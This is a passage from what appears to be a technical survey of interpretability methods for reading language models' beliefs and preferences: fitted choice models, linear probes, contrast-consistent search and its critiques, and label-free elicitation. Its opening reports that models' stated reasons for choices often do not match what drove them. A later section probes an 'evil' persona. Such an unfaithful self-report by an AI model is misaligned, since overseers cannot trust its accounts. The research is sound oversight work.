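A model can report its choice accurately and still be wrong about what led to it. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested this by having a model choose between two options and name one attribute as the most important to its choice. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither was better on all four. Two drugs, for instance, were rated on efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients kept taking them.

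The researchers then fitted a logistic formula to each model's choices. If d_f is how many levels option A is ahead of option B on attribute f, then

logit Pr(A) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

and the attribute whose term β_f d_f most favours the predicted choice counts as its driver. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.9. If A is one level better on efficacy and B two levels better on safety, the terms are +1.2 and −1.8. With everything else equal, the model chooses A 35% of the time, and the driver of its usual choice is safety.

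Across eight model settings and three themes, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. The model's stated reason matched the attribute inferred to have driven its choice in 61.0% of cases. The match rate was similar, at 61.3%, when the same model was asked in a fresh conversation to score each attribute's importance. These rates are weaker than they seem, because when the chosen option is ahead on just two attributes, guessing between them would be right half the time.

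Near-ties between the top two attributes account for some of the mismatches. The stated reason differed from the driver in 42.0% of the cases where the two attributes' contributions were closest, and in 11.0% of the cases with the clearest driver. For this comparison, the researchers defined the driver by the model's actual choice. The models also did not name attributes at random. When the list included an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, they gave it as the reason in at most 0.3% of cases.

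The driver is only inferred from a fitted formula, so Freedman and Toni tested it in 314 cases where it differed from the model's stated reason. They removed one attribute from the problem at a time. Removing the driver changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the stated reason changed it in 36.0%. In these cases, the model's earlier choices were a better guide to what mattered than its stated reason.

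Questions about general preferences can be an unreliable guide too. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated how much weight language models gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Estimates from standard economic tests did not consistently predict how the language models played three games in which these aims conflict, but models of behaviour fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others.

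### What could produce a predictable z

The hidden number z is part of the observer's formula, and its success in predicting a language model's decisions does not show that the model contains anything like it. A simple program could add points for a patient's age and blood pressure, convert the total into a probability and compare that with each instructed threshold. One z would predict all of its outputs almost perfectly, but few people would say that the program believes anything. A language model would produce the same pattern whether it stored an estimate and consulted it for every decision or worked out a new one from the case description each time. Smolin and Wilder claim only that z predicts the decisions, and leave open whether a belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

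Their last experiment suggests that some of the estimate forms while the model is writing. For 30 cases in each domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, without asking for a number. They then had the model continue each piece five times and give a probability. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

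Decisions depended on the reasoning in the same way. Other outputs that followed the same piece of reasoning generally predicted a decision better than outputs that followed a different piece, though even those usually did better than guessing. The trained model and the case therefore partly determine the answer, but the reasoning in a particular run can change it. Measuring before the reasoning begins, or averaging over many runs, would miss that change.

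## Can a trained probe read the answer from hidden states?

Smolin and Wilder could infer a number z from a model's decisions, but they couldn't tell whether anything inside the model corresponds to it. A probe predicts an answer directly from a hidden state, so it needs no word probabilities when it runs. It must be trained on labelled examples, and the meaning of its score depends on those labels.

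### From a hidden state to a score

Building a probe takes four steps:

1. Collect texts, such as statements or questions with proposed answers, and label each one, for example as true or false.
2. Run each text through the model without changing the model, and record the hidden state at one layer and one token.
3. Use some of the texts to find a direction in the space of hidden states that separates the labels. Use others to choose the layer and token.
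4. Test the probe on the remaining texts, then on topics and question formats that were absent from training.

The last token of the text is a common choice in step 2, because a hidden state reflects only the text up to its own position.

The usual way to find the direction is logistic regression. For a hidden state h, it computes

P(true | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Training adjusts the vector w and the number b until the formula gives the labels high probability. It normally also penalises large weights, because a hidden state contains thousands of numbers and many directions could fit a small training set perfectly.

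A simpler method uses the difference of means. If μ₁ is the average hidden state of the true statements and μ₀ that of the false ones, then

d = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = d · (h − m)

where m is the midpoint between the averages. A positive score means "true".

Logistic regression and the difference of means can disagree. Suppose hidden states had only two components, with averages of (2, 6) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. Then d = (1, 4) and m = (1.5, 4), and the difference of means gives a new state (2, 3) a score of 0.5 − 4 = −3.5, or "false". But if the second component varies widely within each class while the first hardly varies, the first is the better guide, and its value of 2 matches the average for true statements. Logistic regression takes this spread into account, much like the discriminant of Cho and colleagues, which divides by the spread of the vectors. The difference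 of means ignores the spread but is less prone to overfitting the training set.

The log-odds δ also measures a hidden state along one direction, but the model's vocabulary fixes that direction and the hidden state comes from the last layer. A probe learns its direction and can use any layer.

### Different labels, different probes

A truth probe is trained on true and false statements, while an output probe is trained to predict the model's own answers. If a model says "yes" when asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, the truth probe should give "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a low score and the output probe should give it a high one. A preference probe is trained on the options a model chooses, where there may be no correct answer.

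Truth probes and output probes are hard to tell apart when the model is usually right. If the model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, its answers differ from the correct ones on only 50. A probe that perfectly predicted the model's answers would therefore also be 95% accurate as a truth probe. Only the questions the model gets wrong can distinguish the two kinds of probe.

An output probe also reproduces the faults in the outputs it is trained on. If a model tends to say "no", its "yes" and "no" answers are biased labels, and the probe learns to predict them. The regression that Zhang and colleagues trained to recover δ in Qwen3 has this limitation.

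Early work mostly concerned truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) and Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of text that the model had not written. The success of these probes suggested that models might represent truth in one general way across subjects. Later experiments tested that idea on a wider range of tasks, using the models' own answers.

### Reading at the answer itself

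The position a probe reads from makes a considerable difference. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions freely and labelled each answer correct or incorrect. In a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. They call such words the exact answer tokens and used a language model to find them in each reply.

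The table gives the AUC for detecting the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B's errors, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last row uses only the lowest score the model gave to any token of the exact answer, without a probe.

| Where the score comes from | Trivia | Pronoun reference | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
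| Probe at the end of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The gain was smaller for Llama 3 8B on trivia, where moving the probe from the end of the reply to the exact answer raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.83.

In the first row, the probe is applied at the end of the question, before the model has written an answer, so it must be predicting whether the model is likely to get the question right rather than judging an answer. Part of an error detector's success may therefore come from recognising difficult questions, which would not help it choose between "Hartford" and "Boston" as answers to the same question.

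Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose among answers, sampling 30 for each question and selecting the one with the highest probe score. This raised accuracy on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions. The gains were large where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one. The most common answer to those questions is wrong by definition, so choosing a different one could hardly lower accuracy.

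The samples also provided labels for a probe on the hidden states. On trivia questions, the probe could predict from a single reply whether the model would give more than ten different answers when asked repeatedly, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models. It was much worse at recognising questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.67.

### Does a truth probe work on a new task?

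To test whether truth has one general representation, Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and applied it to the other nine. Most AUCs were above 0.5, which by itself would support the idea, but the lowest token score in the exact answer, which needs no training, usually did as well or better. The probes may have transferred because they detected the same uncertainty that the output already shows.

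Probes beat that baseline mainly when transferred between tasks that require similar skills, such as from one set of factual questions to another or from one common-sense test to another. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific representations of truth. They could not explain why probes trained on trivia also worked on mathematics but not vice versa.

Their measure of transfer was also generous, because they replaced any AUC below 0.5 with one minus that value. A probe with an AUC of 0.3, which tends to rank wrong answers above right ones, counted as 0.7. This is reasonable for testing whether information is present, but reading a model's answer also requires the right sign. A probe trained on geography is therefore weak evidence about a model's view of assisted dying, even if it classifies geography perfectly.

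### Answers the model almost never gives

Gekhman and colleagues tested each score on pairs of answers to the same question, one correct and one incorrect, because recognising that a question is difficult doesn't help to rank the answers to it. They compared a linear probe with three scores based on the output: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. The table shows some of the scores from Gemma 2 9B for the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

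| Answer | Correct? | Probability of answer | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. Ranking by the answer's probability gets three pairs right, ranking by the probability of "True" gets five, and ranking by the probe's score gets all eight. But the probe gave every answer a probability below one half, including "Volvo Buses", which the model never wrote in 1,000 attempts. As a classifier, the probe would have rejected them all, so its scores do not show that the model is confident of the right answer.

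The training data make it less clear that the probe detects truth. For each training question, the correct example was usually the answer the model gave when it always picked the most probable next token. The incorrect example was a wrong answer sampled with more randomness. A probe that had learned to recognise the model's most probable answer would therefore have fitted these data well. The test results are evidence against this explanation, because such a probe would have chosen "BMW" here and would have been unlikely to give the top score to correct answers that the model never produced.

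The comparison may still overstate the gap between the probe and the output. The probability of "True" was the best of the three output-based scores throughout, but it leaves out the probability of "False". Guo and colleagues found that in Qwen3 models the probability of "True" alone did no better than chance, but its log-odds against "False" were informative. Using the log-odds might have narrowed the gap here.

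The probe helped only a little. Letting it choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the sample sets that lacked it raised accuracy to 32.0%. A probe can rank only answers that have already been written out, and the model's samples often didn't include the right one.

### Probes against the model's own reports

Researchers can use games with hidden information to compare a probe's output with what a model reports when asked directly. The model has to infer the true state of the game from what it has seen, and that state provides exact labels. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play three such games: a repeated game with two actions and a table of payoffs, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player does not know a secret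 word that all the others know.

The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. They also asked the model directly about the hidden fact after the same prompt. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers for four of the five facts: the opponent's strategy, the game's equilibrium (the pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone), an opponent's card, and the identity of the chameleon.

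Asking the model for the secret word worked better than reading it from the hidden state, but the researchers did not train a probe for this test. They considered a standard linear probe unsuitable because the secret words, unlike the cards, have no order, and they wanted to avoid a more complex probe. Instead, they compared the hidden state with the model's own stored vectors for the candidate words. The result therefore does not show how a trained probe would compare with asking.

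Some of the reports also depended on answer words. For the card, Sobotka and colleagues took the probabilities of the numbers 1 to 20 and rescaled them to sum to one, which gives a projected answer distribution. Any of the faults described earlier could have made this distribution less accurate. But they cannot explain the whole gap between the reports and the probe, because the probe still did better for strategies and equilibria, where the model wrote out its estimates in full.

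The probes also had the advantage of training. For the repeated game, they learned from about 2,600 labelled games, while the model had to report without any labelled examples. A probe could also have computed the hidden fact itself from information in the prompt. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of linear predictor on the raw facts of the game. This predictor did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is roughly the share of each action so far. It stayed near chance on the equilibrium, so the model must have computed some of what the probe used.

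The models made poor use of this information. In the repeated game, choosing the best action according to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Part of the problem was a bias toward the action labeled A. When A was the best action, a model often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, it gave B a much lower probability. The models still favored A when the researchers changed the order of the options.

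Sobotka and colleagues also shifted the hidden states along the probe's direction to test whether this changed the model's play. In the repeated game, the shift moved play towards the intended strategy in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, it worked about half the time, no better than chance. They call the probe's estimate an "internal belief", but define this as the most accurate information a linear probe can recover, without assuming that the model uses it.

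### How a probe's accuracy can be inflated

A probe's accuracy also depends on how researchers build the test. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects the results of an earlier version of the same study. The model was Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which runs its layers four times for every token. The data were pairs of replies to the same request, one of which a person had preferred. In the earlier version, a small neural network called the evaluator seemed to identify the preferred reply in 95.2% of cases, and a linear probe in 84.5%. The corrected figures are 64.7% and 61.5%.

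The evaluator's error was one of position. It computes a score s(first, second), which is positive if it favours the first reply. In the original test, the preferred reply c always came before the rejected reply r. Scoring both orders separates the effect of the content from that of the order:

content = ½ [s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order = ½ [s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

The order part averaged +1.26. If the content part is −0.5, the evaluator favours the wrong reply on content, but the original test counts the comparison as correct because s(c, r) is −0.5 + 1.26 = +0.76. When Kirin repeated that test, accuracy was 94.9%, and putting the preferred reply second lowered it to 19.2%. Using only the content part gives 64.7%.

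The linear probe's test questions also appeared in its training data in another form. Kirin trained the probe on the difference between the two hidden states, h_c − h_r, and included each pair a second time with the sign reversed. A random split of these rows could put a difference in the training set and its negative in the test set. Since w · (−x) = −(w · x), a probe that has memorised one row also gets the other right. Keeping both rows of a pair in the same set removes this advantage.

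A third error made the probe look worse than it was. The replies come at the end of each conversation, and the program cut conversations off after 384 tokens. In 615 of 8,000 test pairs, this removed everything that distinguished the two texts, and another 34 pairs were identical to begin with. The probe gave all of these pairs a score of zero, which counted as wrong. Keeping the end of the text and counting ties as half correct raised accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6% for a probe that used all four passes through the layers. The 61.5% comes from a probe that used only the last pass.

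The corrected probe had an accuracy of 61.5%, still better than simple rules such as picking the longer reply (51.8%). Because the labels record which reply people preferred, this result shows that the hidden states carry some information about human preferences. It doesn't establish which reply the model itself would choose.

### Training on the model's own choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict a model's preferences, using labels derived from the model's own choices. They showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and had the model choose which to carry out. From these choices, they computed a utility for each task, with higher values for tasks the model picked more readily. The probe learned to predict this utility from the hidden state at the end of a prompt containing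 only that task.

This design avoids the first two of Kirin's errors because the researchers randomized the order of the tasks and tested the probe on tasks it wasn't trained on. On these new tasks, predicted and measured utilities correlated at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left an entire topic out of training and tested on it, the correlations were 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.

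A probe might achieve this by recognising the kind of task, without any information about how the model values it. To check this, Gilg and colleagues trained a similar probe on vectors from a separate model that only encodes text. It predicted the utilities less well, especially on new topics. They also gave the models a ten-sentence biography to adopt and changed one sentence so that the character either loved or disliked a certain subject. Among 50 tasks, the probe score changed most for the one about that subject in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

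The scores also changed when Gemma played an evil character. Under Gemma's normal instructions, the probe scored harmless replies 4.52 points higher than harmful ones. Under the evil instructions, it scored harmful replies 1.15 points higher. The text-encoding probe still scored harmless replies higher. In Qwen, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

A probe trained only on Gemma's normal choices also predicted some of the evil character's preferences. Its predictions correlated with the character's utilities at +0.24, while Gemma's normal utilities correlated with them at −0.15. The probe therefore did better than assuming the character shares Gemma's usual preferences, but it accounted for only about 6% of the variation.

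The same probe also separated true statements from false ones, although its labels had nothing to do with truth. In Gemma, the average scores of the two groups were 1.9 standard deviations apart. Training a probe to predict one property therefore doesn't guarantee that its direction represents only that property. A high score on a factual statement could reflect its truth, its appeal to the model, or something the two have in common.

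### Changing the choice from inside

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects behaviour. In Gemma, they added it to the hidden states of one task's words and subtracted it from those of the other's. Depending on the sign and strength of the change, the model chose the first of these tasks between about 1% and about 99% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

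In a small trial on Qwen, the same intervention moved choices by only 6 percentage points, although the probe predicted Qwen's utilities slightly better than Gemma's. Removing the direction from Gemma's hidden states left 98 to 99% of its choices unchanged. Strengthening the direction can control Gemma's choices, but the model can evidently choose without it.

Another test, called patching, copies hidden states from one run into another. Gemma read the same two tasks in both orders, and the researchers copied the hidden states at the token that ends the user's message from one run into the other. Replacing them at all layers at once flipped the model's choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases. Replacing them one layer at a time flipped the choice more than half the time from layer 28 to layer 34 but almost never at layer 35, apparently because the model had finished using that information by then.

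A smaller follow-up varied what the two runs had in common. With the same tasks and labels, about 84% of choices flipped. Changing the labels from "A" and "B" to "1" and "2" lowered the flip rate only to about 75%, so most of the effect did not depend on the label words. Replacing both tasks with unrelated ones lowered the rate to about 31%. The remaining flips must reflect a position, since the second prompt no longer contained the original tasks.

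Gilg and colleagues attribute the rest of the effect to information about which task the model preferred, though they call the evidence tentative. But a model that consistently prefers one task will pick it in either order, so copying that preference into the other run should not change the choice. The hidden state may instead mainly record which position to choose, in a form that works best when both runs use the same tasks.

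## Can the answer be found without labels?

The probes described so far all needed labels. People cannot label questions they cannot answer, and labels taken from a model's outputs carry over its biases. Unsupervised methods try to avoid both problems by relying on a constraint that answers should satisfy, for example that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the best-known method of this kind. CCS trains a linear probe on hidden states without labels showing which answers are correct.

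### Contrast pairs

CCS takes a set of yes-or-no questions and turns each into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both texts, and the researchers record the hidden state at the last token of each, h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No".

These hidden states differ partly because one text is true and the other false, and partly because the texts end in different words. A search for whatever separates them would probably find the words. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and do the same for "No":

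u⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺

u⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻

Suppose that, along one direction, "Yes" contributes 10 and "No" contributes 0, while a true text adds 1 and a false one subtracts 1. The cat question then has the values 11 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", and "Are fish mammals?" has 9 and 1. The average is 10 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". Subtracting each word's average removes the effect of the word and leaves only the effect of truth, which is +1 and −1 for cats and −1 and +1 for fish.

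The subtraction depends on having a mixture of yes and no answers. If the right answer to nine questions in ten were yes, the "Yes" texts would average 10.8, and subtracting that would leave +0.2 for those nine and −1.8 for the tenth. If the right answer were always yes, the subtraction would leave zero for every question. Batch calibration has the same weakness. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, so the problem did not arise in their tests.

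### Two conditions on the probe

The probe converts each adjusted hidden state into a number between 0 and 1:

p₊ = σ(w · u⁺ + b)

p₋ = σ(w · u⁻ + b)

If these are the probabilities that the two texts are true, they should sum to one, and one of them should be close to zero. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of this loss over all pairs:

L = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term measures inconsistency and the second measures lack of confidence. Both are necessary, because a probe that always gave 0.5 would make the first term zero, and one that always gave 0 would make the second term zero.

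Let p₊ = 0.8 and p₋ = 0.3. The sum is 1.1, so the first term is 0.1² = 0.01. The second is 0.3² = 0.09, and the loss is 0.10. The probe has now estimated the probability of "yes" twice, as 0.8 and as 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. CCS averages the two:

score = ½ [p₊ + (1 − p₋)] = 0.75

This calculation doesn't use the probability of any output word, but the model's input still contains answer words. Replacing "Yes" with "Correct" would change the hidden states and could change the probe. Subtracting the averages removes only the part of a word's effect that is the same for every question. The method also requires two opposite answers chosen in advance.

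### Which side means yes?

Reversing the signs of w and b turns the outputs 0.8 and 0.3 into 0.2 and 0.7, and the score of 0.75 into 0.25. The reversed probe is just as consistent. Its loss is lower, at 0.05, only because the confidence term rewards outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, correct this by using the smallest of p₊, p₋, 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋. Both probes then have a loss of 0.05, and nothing in the training indicates which one has "yes" and "no" the right way round.

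Burns and colleagues scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed, then reported the higher accuracy, much as Orgad and colleagues did with AUC. This requires knowing the correct answers, and it slightly inflates the accuracy of weak probes. On 400 balanced questions, random guessing scored this way would average about 52%.

They also describe a way to find the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The side where the probe puts the joined statement is then the false side. This works only if the model represents the truth of such combinations and the probe can read it.

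### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all from 2021 or earlier, on ten datasets that included film reviews, news topics and questions about passages. They left T0 out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy | Spread across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-word probabilities | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Answer-word probabilities, calibrated | 67.2% | 6.1 |
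| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across prompt wordings, in percentage points. CCS roughly halved it. The change in accuracy relative to the calibrated probabilities ranged from a gain of 12.7 points for T5 to a loss of 2.2 points for RoBERTa.

In another test, each prompt began with absurdly wrong answers to other questions, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered the calibrated accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, so the strange prefix may simply have disrupted the output, and the drop doesn't show that the model knew better than it answered. The CCS result also depended on which hidden states were used. With those from the decoder, the part of the model that produces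 the text, the prefix lowered CCS accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%.

Principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method, did nearly as well. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Applied to the differences u⁺ − u⁻, it reached 70.1% without requiring probabilities to be consistent or confident. Truth may therefore have been easy to find in these datasets because it was the largest remaining difference between the two halves of a pair.

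### Any feature can satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency conditions. Farquhar and colleagues prove that any way of sorting the questions into two groups can satisfy them perfectly. Let g(q) be 1 if a question contains the letter z and 0 otherwise, and let the probe give

p₊ = g(q)

p₋ = 1 − g(q)

The two outputs always sum to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. The probe's score is g(q), which is unrelated to the answer.

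A second proof covers imperfect probes. It starts with any probe and any desired set of answers. Wherever the two disagree, it replaces both of the probe's outputs with one minus their value, as when 0.8 and 0.3 became 0.2 and 0.7. The new probe gives the desired answers, and its corrected loss is the same as the original's on every question. A low loss is therefore no evidence that the probe has found the truth.

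The proofs assume that the probe can be any function of the question. CCS uses a linear function of the hidden state, which cannot sort questions in every possible way, so experiments are needed to show whether CCS picks up irrelevant features in practice.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues used IMDb film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each contrast pair described a review as positive in one text and negative in the other. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" in the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, and PCA and a clustering method separated the pairs by the added word instead. The CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, split into two groups, and many identified the added word perfectly.

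Few real datasets contain anything so odd, so the next experiment added an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and included her opinion, chosen at random, that the review was positive or that it was negative. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's stated opinion and did poorly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. Logistic regression trained with labels could still classify the reviews, so the hidden states still contained that information.

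Both distractions affected the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL less, and Alice's opinion had a clear effect only when the prompt repeated it several times. The probes may also not have detected an opinion at all. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could succeed by detecting repetition, because the final "positive" or "negative" in one text of each pair matches the word in Alice's opinion.

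A third experiment made repetition a less likely explanation. Alice now had to choose the topic of a short text, but she had not yet stated an opinion on it. Worked examples showed that she disliked capitalism and gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, although they did well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right answer.

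Ordinary changes to a prompt's wording also affected the results. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally raised the accuracy of the unsupervised methods. A researcher without labels could not tell which prompt gave the better probe.

One possible defence is that a model contains only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what many different groups and people believe. Adding more logical rules would not solve the problem. A rule that anyone who accepts P and "if P then Q" must accept Q would exclude features for bananas and sheds, but a feature representing the opinions of a coherent character would pass, so consistency can't show whether a feature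 represents the model's own belief or someone else's.

### Removing a distractor before the search

"Banana" can mislead the probe even though the word appears in both halves of a pair and should cancel out. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) proposes that a model may represent combinations of features, such as "positive" followed by "Banana", along separate directions. The difference between the two halves then depends on which word follows.

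In the earlier numerical example, the answer word created a gap of 10 between the halves, and truth changed that gap by 2 in either direction. If "Banana" widens the gap by 4 and "Shed" narrows it by 4, subtracting the overall average of 10 leaves +4 or −4 from the added word and only +2 or −2 from truth. The sign of the result then depends on the added word, whatever the review's content.

Laurito and colleagues remove this effect in three steps:

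1. Average the two hidden states in each pair. The effect of truth largely cancels, because one half is true and the other false, but the effect of the added word remains.
2. Group the pairs by these averages, which should separate bananas from sheds.
3. Subtract the means and adjust the scale within each group, instead of over the whole dataset, and then train the probe.

In the example, this subtracts 14 from the banana gaps and 6 from the shed gaps, leaving +2 or −2 in both groups. On film reviews with random words, CCS's average accuracy for Mistral-7B rose from 53% to 77%, and PCA's rose from 51% to 81%. Logistic regression, which uses labels, reached 94%.

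The correction requires each group to contain a mixture of answers. If the groups formed around political topics and the model answered no to every question on one topic, the subtraction would erase that answer. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the correction also cannot distinguish a model's knowledge from its simulation of someone else's. However, their experiments weaken one part of the case against CCS. They could not reproduce a failure that Farquhar and colleagues had reported on the topic-classification texts, where CCS remained accurate on three models even without the new correction.

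### Checking a statement against its opposite

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, test whether a CCS probe stays consistent when the statement itself is reversed. Their method, Polarity-Aware CCS, pairs a safe statement with a harmful one. Some pairs differ only by the word "not", while others express opposing views in different words, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". Adding "Yes" and "No" to each statement gives four inputs. Let s₊ and s₋ be the probe's outputs for the safe statement, and t₊ and t₋ those for the harmful one.

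Agreeing with the safe statement should give about the same output as rejecting the harmful one. The first metric, Polar Consistency, measures the discrepancy:

PC = ½ [(s₊ − t₋)² + (s₋ − t₊)²] × sign(s₊ − t₊) × sign(t₋ − s₋)

The signs make the result negative if the probe favours one statement when the inputs end in "Yes" and the other when they end in "No". Despite the metric's name, a perfectly consistent probe scores zero. The second metric, the Contradiction Index, is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

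CI = s₊t₊ + s₋t₋

If the probe outputs 0.92 and 0.08 for the safe statement and 0.11 and 0.89 for the harmful one, PC is about 0.001 and CI is 0.17. CI is necessary because a probe that always output 0.5 would have a PC of zero, but its CI would be 0.5.

Neither metric shows which statement the probe favours. Subtracting each of the four outputs from one makes the probe favour the harmful statement but leaves both metrics unchanged. Finding this out requires a separate accuracy measure, which relies on people having sorted the statements into safe and harmful.

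Sadiekh and colleagues applied the method to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Larger models separated safe from harmful statements more accurately, and instruction-tuned models were more stable. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores worsened only in the models that had separated the statements well, which suggests that those models' probes had depended on the negation.

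This control can expose a probe that ignores what a sentence means, but it cannot show that the probe measures belief. A feature that tracks what polite people would say could also respond to "not" and score very well on both metrics.

### More constraints from several solutions

CCS handles only questions with two opposite answers. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, extend it to problems with many possible answers. Their method, LOVER, has a model write several solutions to a problem and adds "This is a true answer." or "This is a false answer." to each. A small neural network reads the hidden states and gives each version a probability of being correct. Its training imposes three requirements:

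- For each solution, the two versions should satisfy the CCS loss.
- Solutions that reach the same final answer should have equal probabilities.
- The probabilities of the different final answers should sum to one, with most of the total on a single answer.

The third requirement can also determine the sign. With three possible answers, a correct network might give 1, 0 and 0. The reversed network would give 0, 1 and 1, which is penalized because the outputs sum to two instead of one. With exactly two answers, the reversed outputs still sum to one, so this requirement can't distinguish the two networks.

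When the researchers left out this third requirement, the network tended to give every "true" version a probability of 1 and every "false" version 0. It had learned to recognise the added sentence, which is the signal that subtracting the averages in CCS is meant to remove.

LOVER can choose an answer by taking the solution with the highest probability or by adding up the probabilities of all solutions that reach the same answer. The table compares both methods with a majority vote among the solutions and with the same network trained on correct labels. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

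| Model and test | Majority vote | LOVER, highest | LOVER, sum | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 43.8% | 50.4% | 53.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 76.0% | 70.6% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 89.5% | 83.5% | 91.4% | 92.1% |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU-Pro | 41.1% | 40.4% | 41.8% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 50.6% | 52.7% | 55.6% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Pro | 57.0% | 59.3% | 61.2% | 61.1% |

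Across four tests and these three models, the sum averaged 3.3 points higher than majority voting and beat it in 11 of 12 comparisons. It reached about 95% of the accuracy of the network trained with labels. But the sum also favors answers with more votes, because each solution adds another probability. Choosing the answer with the single highest probability removes that advantage, and was about as accurate on average as majority voting. Much of the improvement therefore came from combining the hidden states with the vote.

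Farquhar and colleagues' argument still applies. A network that always chose the largest number among the final answers would satisfy all three requirements perfectly. LOVER also assumes that one of the sampled answers is correct, which has no clear meaning for a question of taste.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), does not examine hidden states. It searches for a complete set of "True" and "False" labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. For a dataset D of claims xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the mutual predictability is

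P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

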